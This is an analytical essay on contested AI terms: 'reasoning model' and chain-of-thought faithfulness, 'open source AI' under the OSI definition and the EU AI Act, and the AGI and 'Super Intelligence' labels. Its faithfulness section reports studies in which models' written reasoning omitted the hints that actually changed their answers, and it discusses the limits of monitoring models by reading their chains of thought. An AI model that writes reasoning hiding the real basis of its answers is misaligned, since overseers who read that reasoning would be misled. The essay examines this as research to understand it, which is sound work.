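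Apple's measurements remain a useful record of how 2025 models carried out long procedures without tools, but they were a poor guide to what later systems would solve. The proofs don't show whether a chain of thought is an accurate record of the model's reasoning, because a proof checker examines only the proof, not the account of how it was found.

### Whether the written steps show the process

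Researchers call a chain of thought "faithful" if it matches the process that produced the answer. They can't observe that process directly, so they alter the chain of thought or the question and see whether the answer changes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four such tests that researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2023.

| Test | What the researchers do | Warning sign |
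|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Ask for the answer without the chain of thought | The answer is the same, so the text may be unnecessary |
| Adding mistakes | Put an error into the chain of thought | The answer doesn't change |
| Filler | Replace the chain of thought with meaningless tokens | The answer doesn't change |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the chain of thought but keep its meaning | The answer changes, so something besides the meaning mattered |

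These tests can show that an answer depends on the text, but not that the text mentions every influence on the answer. In another 2023 study, Miles Turpin and colleagues looked for missing influences by hinting at a wrong answer in the prompt or reordering the options in a multiple-choice test. The hints changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined pairs of questions that can't both be answered "yes", such as whether one river is longer than another and the same question with the rivers swapped. If a model answers "yes" to both and gives a plausible argument each time, at least one of the arguments can't be the real reason for its answer.

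A more recent method changes the factor given as decisive in the chain of thought. If a model rejects a loan because of the applicant's low income, researchers can raise only the income. If the model still rejects the loan, the stated reason was probably not the real one. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test of this kind and proposes also using it in training to reward models whose explanations correctly predict their behaviour.

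The results have been mixed from the start. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the source of the four tests, found that models relied heavily on their chain of thought in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Larger models were less faithful on most tasks, though *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* mistakenly reports this finding as larger models being more faithful. The benefit of a chain of thought did not seem to come only from the extra computation or from its exact wording, which suggests that its content also contributes.

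*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found that models trained as reasoning models were generally more faithful than ordinary models, though not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another study that found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, substantially more faithful than ordinary models. That study used only one multiple-choice test and one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer, so the advantage may not extend to open-ended work. By August 2026 the position paper on self-consistency still held that nothing guarantees a faithful chain of thought.

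*Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from "monitorability", which is how well a reader can use the chain of thought to spot what a model is doing. A chain of thought can contain nothing false and still omit the factor that mattered most. Monitorability varies sharply between model families, so a result for one company's product may not hold for another's.

Whether a chain of thought reflects how a model reached its answer matters for safety, because developers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading these chains. When OpenAI launched o1, it wrote that a hidden chain could let it "read the mind" of the model, "assuming it is faithful and legible". For that reason it chose not to train the raw text to follow its policies. It showed users a summary written by the model instead, so the "thoughts" they read were an account of a chain of thought that may itself have been an incomplete account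 of the model's process.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025) calls it unwise to depend on a model's intermediate text for monitoring in safety-critical work until there is better evidence that the text corresponds to the model's internal computation. Kambhampati and colleagues agree that intermediate text improves performance, but object to treating it as an explanation for the user, since the training rewards only the answer. They note that DeepSeek's first version of R1 tended to mix English and Chinese, and that the company added training to make its text more readable. This made the text look more like an explanation, but it isn't evidence that the explanation became more accurate.

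They also criticise DeepSeek for presenting the word "aha" in R1's output as a moment of insight. A person who says "aha" has just had a change of mind, whereas the only change in the model is that it has one more token to read. That token affects everything the model writes next, and "aha" may well make a change of approach more likely, but this has to be measured and can't be inferred from the word's appearance in the output.

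The measurements support using chains of thought as clues. A plan to cheat in one is good reason to investigate, but finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Wishful mnemonics and suggestive definitions

Researchers warned one another about such names long before language models. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), McDermott complained about routines named "UNDERSTAND" and called such names "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic here is a name that reminds programmers what a piece of code is for.

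McDermott wrote that the habit of naming things by purpose came from ordinary programming, where it is "liberating and enlightening" (quoted in TurnTrout's *Danger of suggestive terminology*). Such names are easy to check there. A colleague can give a routine called "SORT" a jumbled list and see whether it comes back in order. "UNDERSTAND" has no such test, so the name assumes what the researcher is supposed to prove. "Reasoning trace" has the same fault, because it assumes that the text records reasoning, which is what studies of faithfulness are trying to find out.

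In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) describe a similar habit in modern machine-learning papers. They call a new technical term a "suggestive definition" if its everyday meaning implies a claim that nobody has argued for. Their examples include "curiosity" and "fear" as names for training techniques, and "thought vectors" for lists of numbers inside a model. They argue that once a field has adopted such a term, every later paper confuses its readers, whether it uses the term or replaces it.

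They say the harm goes beyond confusion, since researchers can hide a lack of progress by giving an unsolved problem's name to an easier task. "Reading comprehension" was once a grand challenge for AI, but in many papers it came to mean accurate predictions on a particular set of questions. Researchers who examined one such set, about news articles, found that a system could answer 73% of the questions from a single sentence and that only 2% required several. High scores on that test are therefore weak evidence that a system can follow an article.

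Lipton and Steinhardt also criticise a study that reported "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer. The program sorted images that resembled its training data, while a dermatologist has to handle any condition a patient brings to the clinic. They include mistakes from their own papers, which makes it harder to blame the problem on a few careless researchers.

The Apple dispute shows how these words affect the interpretation of data. Everyone agreed that models wrote less text on the hardest puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues described this as a reduction in "reasoning effort". *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* suggested that the models had "implicitly recognized their inability" to finish. Lawsen called the shorter output a reasonable engineering decision. The data were token counts, and each party explained them with a different human motive. Lawsen could at least cite a model's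 own statement that it was stopping for brevity, but studies of faithfulness give reason to doubt such statements.

Kambhampati and colleagues list other research in which they think the word "reasoning" misled researchers. Some papers treat longer text as proof that a model has learned to reason, and others treat shorter text as proof that it reasons efficiently. Another paper claimed that its model had become "more optimal" than A*, a search method that mathematicians have proved optimal, because the model's intermediate text was shorter. In these cases, researchers drew bad conclusions in anthropomorphic language, but showing that the language caused the conclusions would take an experiment on researchers like those on ordinary readers.

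### How common the language is

Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often paper abstracts describe AI in human terms. They adapted a method from *AnthroScore* (2024), which hides the name of the system in a sentence and has a language model predict the missing word. The score is:

A = log [ P("he" or "she") / P("it") ]

Suppose the sentence is "The model decides which witness to believe." If the predictor gives "he" or "she" a 6% chance and "it" a 2% chance, the ratio is 3. Its logarithm is positive, so the sentence counts as anthropomorphic. Ibrahim and Cheng count an abstract as anthropomorphic if it contains at least one such sentence.

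Researchers examined 158,847 computer science abstracts from 2023 and 2024 that mention a "system", "network" or "model". The share using anthropomorphic language rose from 34% to 40% over the two years. Among papers on large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In an older collection of papers on language technology, it rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Papers on interpretability, ethics and dialogue systems had the highest rates.

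The trend in the rates is more reliable than the rates themselves. The paper's chart of the 2023–24 rates stops at 30%, which does not fit the figures in its text. The paper counts any abstract with at least one positive sentence, so longer abstracts would raise the rate even if nobody's style had changed. *AnthroScore* found that the verb most typical of high-scoring sentences was "learn", a standard technical term in machine learning. The data end in December 2024, three months after o1's release, so they can't show how the term "reasoning model" affected researchers' language.

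Ibrahim and Cheng are concerned more with the assumptions behind the words than with the words themselves. If researchers picture a model as a reasoner, they may assume that it should work through problems in sentences. One alternative that Ibrahim and Cheng cite lets a model pass its internal numbers from step to step without turning them into words. Teams have built and published such systems, so the label has not prevented this work. It is harder to tell whether the label has delayed it, and Ibrahim and Cheng do not measure that.

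### Replacing the words

Some critics want researchers to give up anthropomorphic vocabulary altogether. *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"* (Inie, Zukerman and Bender, 2026), which Glessmer (2026) summarises in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*, makes this case. It sorts anthropomorphic language into eight categories: cognition, products of cognition such as "skills", emotion, communication, agency, human roles such as "tutor", names and pronouns, and biological metaphors. It then suggests replacements.

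| Common wording | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Probabilistic automation |
| Speech recognition | Automatic transcription |
| The model shows bias | The model reflects bias |
| ChatGPT assisted the students | The students used ChatGPT |
| Answer | Output |

Some of these are clear improvements. "The students used ChatGPT" attributes the decision to the people who made it, and "automatic transcription" describes what the machine produces. "Probabilistic automation" is less helpful because it describes a spam filter as well as a system that proves theorems. It also wouldn't narrow the overly broad category "AI".

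Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object to "reasoning" and "chain of thought" in particular. They prefer to discuss what a system is "good for" instead of what it is "good at", which moves attention from the machine's supposed skills to a person's purpose. They argue that the term "artificial intelligence" makes people expect high competence, a claim that Langer and colleagues' experiment only partly supports. Bender and Inie admit that new wording may feel awkward and that technical descriptions often mean little to ordinary users.

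The argument for keeping the familiar words is that they are short and often help people predict what a system will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to describe a thing as having beliefs and goals when doing so is the best practical way to predict its behaviour. "Reasoning model" meets that standard fairly well. It leads a buyer to expect better results on mathematics and code, slower responses and higher costs, and it replaces a sentence about reinforcement learning. Comparisons between models and humans have also led to discoveries. Ibrahim and Cheng credit them with helping to inspire chain-of-thought prompting, and *AnthroScore* points out that users often get better results by addressing a model as if it could think.

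The label "reasoning" correctly suggests that a model will do better on hard problems. But it wrongly suggested that a 2025 model would follow a procedure it was given, and it still suggests that readers can trust the displayed steps. Researchers could therefore treat the label as a set of predictions and test each one separately, much as McDermott wanted colleagues to show that "G0034" deserved a better name.

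Even some critics accept these terms if their limits are clear. Lipton and Steinhardt accept suggestive language when authors qualify it properly, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls such terms useful shorthand when their scope is explicit. This rule is reasonable for the body of a paper, but the 2022 paper on chain of thought followed it and still had "reasoning" in its title, which far more people see than the caveat several pages later.

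## "Open source AI"

People disagree about which files and permissions a developer must provide to call a model "open source AI". The label should otherwise be easier to check than "reasoning model", because anyone can read a model's licence and see which files its developer has published. The disagreement has legal consequences because the EU's AI Act exempts the makers of some open-source models from certain duties, so a company that uses the label loosely could claim an exemption it doesn't qualify for.

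### What the words promise for software

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and edit. A compiler translates it into machine instructions, which are very hard to read, so customers who receive only those instructions can run the program but can't easily find out how it works or change it. Open source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose, even to compete with the people who wrote it.

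Such licences are older than the name "open source". Richard Stallman had campaigned for "free software" since the 1980s, on the moral ground that people should control the programs they use. In February 1998, soon after Netscape announced that it would publish the code of its web browser, a group of programmers and advocates met in Palo Alto, California, to discuss how to win over more companies. "Free" made people think of price, and the moral argument put managers off. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, suggested "open source". Stallman objected that the new phrase left out the idea of freedom.

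The phrase "open source" was partly marketing, like "large action model", but its promoters soon gave it a fixed meaning. They founded the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that publishes a definition of open source software and decides which licences meet it. Under that definition, the published code must be "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program", so deliberately scrambled code doesn't qualify. Developers who saw the phrase on a program could mostly rely on it without consulting a lawyer, and a company that applies it to an AI model benefits from that trust.

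### Why a model is different

No part of an AI model corresponds neatly to source code. Training code turns a large collection of data into weights, which are as unreadable as a compiled program. But people can modify the weights without the original data by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training briefly on new examples.

Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* describes a consensus that the key elements of an AI system are its training data, the code for training and running it, and its parameters, including the weights. A developer can publish any of these under a permissive or restrictive licence and keep the rest secret.

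| Part | What it allows someone to do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model on their own computers and fine-tune it |
| Training code | See how the developer filtered the data and trained the model |
| Training data | Look for personal information, copyrighted works or exam questions, and train a similar model from scratch |
| Licence | Do these things legally, within whatever limits it sets |

An "open-weight" model is one whose weights anyone can download. The term makes no claim about the other three parts.

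### The 2024 definition and its critics

The Open Source Initiative began consulting on a definition for AI in 2022, and InfoQ's *OSI Releases New Definition for Open Source AI* (2024) reported the release of version 1.0 two years later. An open source AI system must come with the freedom to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose, without asking permission. To make those freedoms usable, the Open Source Initiative requires the developer to publish:

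- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data;
- information about the training data that would let a skilled person build "a substantially equivalent system".

The developer must describe all the training data, including any it can't share, and explain how it obtained, selected and labelled the data, but it does not have to publish them. It must also list the public data sets and those available from third parties, and say where to get them. A hospital could therefore train a model on patients' records, describe the records in detail, keep them private and still call the model open source. Someone rebuilding the model would need similar records of their own and would get a similar model, not an identical one.

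The Open Source Initiative defends this compromise by arguing that training data is not equivalent to source code, because people who modify a trained model don't necessarily use the original data.

Some critics think the definition asks for too little. The Free Software Foundation holds that a machine-learning program is not free unless its training data is free too. It accepts that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold medical records, but would still call the program nonfree. Singapore's framework for generative AI also expects an open-source model to come with all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain it from scratch, according to *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025).

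The strict critics' best argument is that outsiders can't check a developer's description of its training data without seeing the data. With the data, for example, Apple's researchers could have searched for the exam questions they suspected models had already seen. From a description, they could have learned only what kinds of sources the developer used.

Other critics think the definition asks for too much. Meta responded in 2024 that there was no single definition of open source AI. Qiu and colleagues report that industry developers prefer a looser standard, under which open weights and a non-proprietary licence are enough, even if the licence limits commercial use.

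The practical case for the looser standard is that few people could use anything beyond the weights. If training a model took 10²⁵ operations, a chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 300 years to repeat the work, and a thousand such chips would need about four months. Most users will only run or fine-tune the weights. But this argument shows only that the weights are the most useful part, and "open-weight" already describes a model released with nothing else. It also doesn't justify limits on commercial use, which are unrelated to the cost of retraining.

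Even specialists can get the Open Source Initiative's definition wrong. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) says it requires the release of training data. Stricter critics wanted that requirement, but the definition does not include it.

### What the label is worth in the EU

The AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. For open-source developers, Article 53(2) removes two documentation duties, and Article 54(6) removes the duty of companies outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Slaughter and May explain the effect of these exemptions in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*

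| Duty | Other models | Qualifying open-source models | Models with systemic risk, open or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |

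The EU AI Act classifies the most advanced models as posing "systemic risk". Their providers have extra duties, such as testing for dangers and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and economic growth and are already fairly transparent. The copyright duties remain because a developer can publish a model's weights without revealing what it trained the model on.

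Finished AI products have a separate exemption. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) explain in *Red Teaming AI Policy* that open-source AI systems fall outside the Act unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or come under its disclosure rules. The disclosure rules cover chatbots, so the developer of a free, open-source chatbot still has to make sure users know they are talking to a machine.

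The exemption probably saves a model's developer only a modest amount. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that complying with the Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, but an open-source developer avoids only three of the five duties in the table. The saving matters most to small teams without lawyers, the kind of developer the exemption's supporters had in mind.

### Llama and the charge of open-washing

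Yew and colleagues use "open-washing" to mean claiming the benefits of open source while giving little of value to others. A company might withhold parts of the technology, publish thin documentation or attach a restrictive licence. Yew and colleagues were mostly predicting how companies could exploit the Act, since few had yet had reason to try, but Meta had already been accused of open-washing over its Llama models.

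Meta has promoted Llama as open source since 2023. Its licence lets most companies use, modify and sell products built on the models without paying, but it has several restrictions:

- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users just before a Llama version came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse.
- Users must follow a policy that forbids a list of uses, such as developing weapons.
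- Until Llama 3.1, in July 2024, nobody could use Llama's output to improve a rival language model. Since then they can, but if they distribute the new model, its name must begin with "Llama".
- With Llama 4, in April 2025, Meta withheld the licence from companies based in the EU, though their customers could use products that others had built on it.

On 10 April 2025, a group of 31 members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, asking the Commission to reject such claims to the label. The Open Source Initiative's *Mislabelling of Open Source AI* (2025) reproduces the letter. The signatories were 18 Socialists and Democrats, five Greens, four liberals, two members of the centre-right European People's Party, one member of the Left and one independent. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, identifies one of them, Brando Benifei,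 as Parliament's rapporteur for the Act, the member who led its work on the law.

The signatories wrote that a few very large companies called their AI open source while restricting its use to keep competitors out. They cited Llama, saying that Meta forbade people to train other AI systems with it and required anyone who built a "highly successful" system on it to negotiate a special licence. Both claims overstated the restrictions in the licence then in force. Meta had already relaxed the rule on training other models, and the requirement to negotiate applied only to companies that already had 700 million users when a version was released, not to start-ups that grew later. The signatories were still right that the licence did not meet the usual definition of open source, which allows no exceptions for competitors of any size.

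They also argued that if a developer withholds code and details of its training data, small businesses building on the model can't assess the risks of bias or of breaking copyright and data-protection law, even though the Act may hold those businesses responsible for the finished product.

### The Commission's conditions

De Gregorio had pointed out that the Act's exemption could be read strictly, which would exclude most popular open-weight models, or loosely, which might let risky models avoid scrutiny. He overstated both dangers, because a model that doesn't qualify for the exemption is subject only to the ordinary duties in the table, and a model that poses systemic risk can't qualify. Developers still needed to know which reading the Commission would apply.

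The Commission answered in July 2025 with its guidelines. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the European Commission says that it will base its enforcement on them. A licence must allow everyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and a developer whose licence lacks any of these rights loses the exemption. The European Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

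- limits to research or non-commercial use;
- a ban on distributing the model or its parts;
- a requirement for an additional licence above a certain number of users;
- a requirement for separate commercial licences for particular uses.

A developer may still demand credit, or require people who share modified versions to use the same terms. It may check users' identities for security, as long as it doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. It may also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and based on objective criteria.

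The guidelines also exclude models that the developer monetises, and the Commission interprets monetisation broadly. It includes charging businesses for a model that is free for academics, making users buy support, and offering the model only on a website that charges for access or shows advertisements. Collecting users' personal data also counts, unless the developer uses it only for security. A company can still give away its weights and sell optional extras, such as a premium version or technical help.

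Finally, the developer must publish the weights and explain the model's architecture and use. The information on use must at least cover the kinds of input and output the model handles, what it can and can't do, and the tools other companies need to build it into their products. An exempt developer therefore doesn't have to prepare formal documentation for those companies, but it must still publish much of what they need to know. The regulator loses more information than those companies do, because the developer no longer has to keep a file on how it trained and tested the model.

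These conditions addressed the letter's complaint about licences but not the one about missing information. A developer can qualify without releasing its training code or the detailed account of its data that the Open Source Initiative requires, though it must publish a summary of the training content.

The EU's conditions are looser than the initiative's definition on code, data and safety restrictions, but stricter on making money, since open source licences have always allowed people to sell copies. The EU also denies exemptions to models with systemic risk, a rule with no equivalent in the initiative's definition. A company could therefore publish everything about a very powerful model and still have to meet every duty in the table.

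### Three models and three tests

Three models from 2024 and 2025 show how the tests differ in practice. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has the restrictive licence described above. DeepSeek's R1 has the permissive MIT licence. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes the training data and code for OLMo 2 13B along with its weights.

The EU test also requires an estimate of training compute. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token of training text, with about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights.

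- Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵.
- DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, and trained that model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is 3.3 × 10²⁴. Training the model to reason added to this, but probably not enough to triple it.
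- OLMo 2 13B has 13 billion weights and saw about 5 trillion tokens, for an estimate of 4 × 10²³.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Meta's own, with restrictions | MIT | Apache 2.0, also permissive |
| Full training code | No | No | Yes |
| Training data | Described briefly | Described briefly | Published |
| Above the 10²⁵ threshold | Yes | Probably not | No |
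| Everyday usage: can people download it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU exemption | No | Probably | Probably |
| Open Source Initiative's definition | No | No | Yes |

Llama 3.1 405B fails the EU test because of both its user limit and its training compute. Smaller versions of Llama 3.1 had the same licence, so the user limit would disqualify them too. Without it, they might qualify, because the Commission accepts reasonable safety restrictions, but they would still fail the Open Source Initiative's definition.

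DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama come with roughly the same components and differ mainly in their licenses. DeepSeek sells online access to its models, but anyone can download R1 and run it without paying. Models like R1 divide opinion the most, since the European Commission would probably treat R1 as open source and the Open Source Initiative would not. People who want to modify R1 may not care, but someone investigating whether it was trained on copyrighted books would find the "open source" label misleading.

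The most open of the three is also the least capable. Similarly, Qiu and colleagues found that companies tend to keep more of their stronger models closed, and that Google releases weaker open models alongside stronger closed ones.

### Whether the exemption changes what companies release

Qiu and colleagues used game theory to study how a legal definition of open source affects developers. In their model, a company chooses an openness level ω between 0 (unreleased) and 1 (fully open), and a regulator sets a threshold θ. The company's cost is:

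α₀ω + cα₁(1 − ω) + p, with p charged only if ω < θ

The first term, which rises with openness, is the cost of documenting and releasing a model with initial performance α₀. The second is the cost of hosting the model after another company has improved it to performance α₁, where c is the cost per unit of performance. Hosting gets cheaper as the model becomes more open, because users run it themselves. The last term, p, is the cost of the legal duties that apply to a model below the threshold.

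Opening a model also costs the company subscription and licence revenue, which a better reputation only partly replaces. If the threshold θ is slightly above the openness the company would have chosen anyway, opening the model further is worth it to avoid the penalty p. If θ is far above that level, or the model earns a lot of money, the company pays p and stays closed. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a model's initial performance determines whether raising the penalty or the threshold has more effect on a company's decision.

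Their model reduces openness to one number, whereas R1 has a fully open licence but closed data. But the model does explain why a very strict definition might not lead developers to publish more data. The EU exemption frees a developer from three duties, and a company that considers its training data a valuable secret would be unlikely to reveal it in return. The guidelines' lower threshold gives companies a more realistic reason to remove a user limit or a ban on commercial use.

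### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that it can examine models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. There appears to be no public decision yet on whether a particular licence qualifies as open source.

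All three models in the table also have more time, because the European Commission gives providers until 2 August 2027 to meet the duties for models that were on the market before August 2025. The 2026 amendments to the Act that Gao lists delay the rules on high-risk systems and ban AI that produces non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. They do not alter the open-source exemption.

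### "Open-weight" in American policy

American policymakers have moved towards the narrower term "open-weight". The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in Congress, referred to "open source foundation models" as possibly exempt from data disclosure, but Qiu and colleagues note that it did not define the term. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged "open-source and open-weight" AI, which at least distinguished the two.

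By 2026 the debate was mostly about "open-weight" models. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* describes an industry letter of 24 July that argued that downloadable models widen access and give users more control. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that the four companies backed it. Meta had called Llama open source for years, but the letter used the more accurate term "open-weight".

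The "open-weight" label can bring its own regulatory advantage. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that open-weight models from US companies were exempt from the US administration's voluntary safety review of new frontier models. The EU, by contrast, applies all its duties to the most advanced models, however open they are.

A blanket exemption for open weights is hard to justify on safety grounds. De Gregorio points out that once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't monitor how people use them or limit access, and others can cheaply remove the model's safety training. A review before release is therefore more important for an open-weight model than for one that a company can correct or withdraw later. The industry letter's points about access and control are reasons to allow such models, but they don't justify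 releasing them untested.

"Open-weight" accurately describes how people can get a model, but regulators still have to find out what the model can do, and changing the name can't solve that problem.

### China's draft export controls

China also plans to treat open-source AI more leniently, but for different reasons and by a different test. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, open and closed, since June 2026. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to large models and agents (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*). The proposal would exempt technologies that have already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

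In its published answers to journalists, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce said that companies releasing new AI technology as open source would qualify for automatic licensing, which would let them export it almost as soon as they reported it. The required reports would give the government a record of each release.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft controls would also cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through programming interfaces. Such access keeps the weights on the developer's computers, so people can use a model without possessing it.

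China would ban the export of some technologies altogether, including the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of agents that serve critical infrastructure or defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Automatic licensing would presumably not help with these, since exporters could not get a licence for them.

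The exemption for existing technology applies only if it is already public, so a restrictive licence like Llama's might not matter. But publishing a model's weights does not reveal how the developer trained it, so if the final rules cover a training method, a company that has released only the weights may have to show that the method is public too. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and companies must register exports of the listed technologies until the final version takes effect.

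## "AGI" and "Super Intelligence"

There is no agreed test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the people who use the term disagree about what a system must do to qualify. "Superintelligence" used to be clearer. Most writers meant AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, the sense that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made familiar. In September 2026 the US government adopted "Super Intelligence", as two capitalised words, as its name for all AI.

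### Rival definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud coined "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 while writing about military technology. He meant systems that could substitute for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. They rated systems by the range of mental tasks they could handle and the share of skilled adults they could outperform, and called the top level superintelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet considers a system general if it learns unfamiliar skills efficiently, regardless of how many skills it already has.

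Suppose a program outperforms skilled staff at almost every office job but can't control a robot, and needs months of retraining for an unfamiliar kind of work. It might meet OpenAI's definition, depending on how much of the economy's value comes from office work. It would not meet Chollet's, because it learns slowly. DeepMind's researchers could rate its performance high and its learning low without having to decide whether it is AGI.

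Some of the executives trying to build AGI now criticize the term. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2025 that it was not very useful because people define it in different ways. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called it a marketing term and prefers "powerful AI", which he describes as smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields. Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Nadella also had a commercial reason to object, because Microsoft stood to lose money and access to technology if OpenAI made such a claim.

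### A contract that depended on the word

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had arrived. Reaching AGI would free OpenAI from the licence, so OpenAI had an interest in a loose definition and Microsoft in a strict one. The companies changed the arrangement three times.

| Date | How the agreement treated AGI |
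|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board decides when the company has reached it, and Microsoft has no rights to what follows |
| 2023 | OpenAI reaches it when its systems can generate about $100 billion in profit, according to The Information, a technology news site |
| October 2025 | A panel of independent experts must confirm any announcement by OpenAI |
| April 2026 | It no longer affects the main payments or the licence |

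The profit test had little to do with intelligence, since a lucrative advertising tool could have passed it and a system that made great discoveries but earned little would have failed. The expert panel was a better test of ability, but its members would still have needed a definition of AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel confirmed AGI, although Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

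Under terms in place since April 2026, OpenAI's payments run until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of what its technology achieves. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Dates were easier to write into a contract than a capability label because nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived.

### How the US government renamed AI

In contrast, the US government gave a fairly precise term a much looser meaning. President Trump began looking for a new name for AI during protests over data centres and growing worry about jobs. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that Trump's advisers had warned that public distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterm elections. Trump ran several polls about alternatives on his social network, Truth Social, and "superior intelligence" won at least one of them. In another, "super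 intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On 22 September 2026, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that US documents would use the "much more accurate" word "super". He also rejected international control of AI and promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in". The White House did not immediately respond when Walker asked whether Trump was referring to the existing meaning of "superintelligence". The next day, the State Department told diplomats in one of its bureaus to start using the new term, according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'* (2026).

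Trump made the change official on 29 September with Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. They don't have to change statutes or existing regulations, contracts and grants. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes a clause under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms where the order applies. The order sets no deadline for completing the switch.

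Trump has mostly argued that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake or like a hoax. The order instead says that the new name "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of AI, and that today's frontier systems far exceed what people had in mind when the old name appeared (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

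The historical part of that argument is weak. Bender (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 1955 Dartmouth proposal rested on a conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". Its writers had envisaged that goal, though they had made almost no progress towards it. Bender, like LaCroix and colleagues, thinks "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start. If so, Trump replaced one marketing term with another that covers just as mixed a set of technologies.

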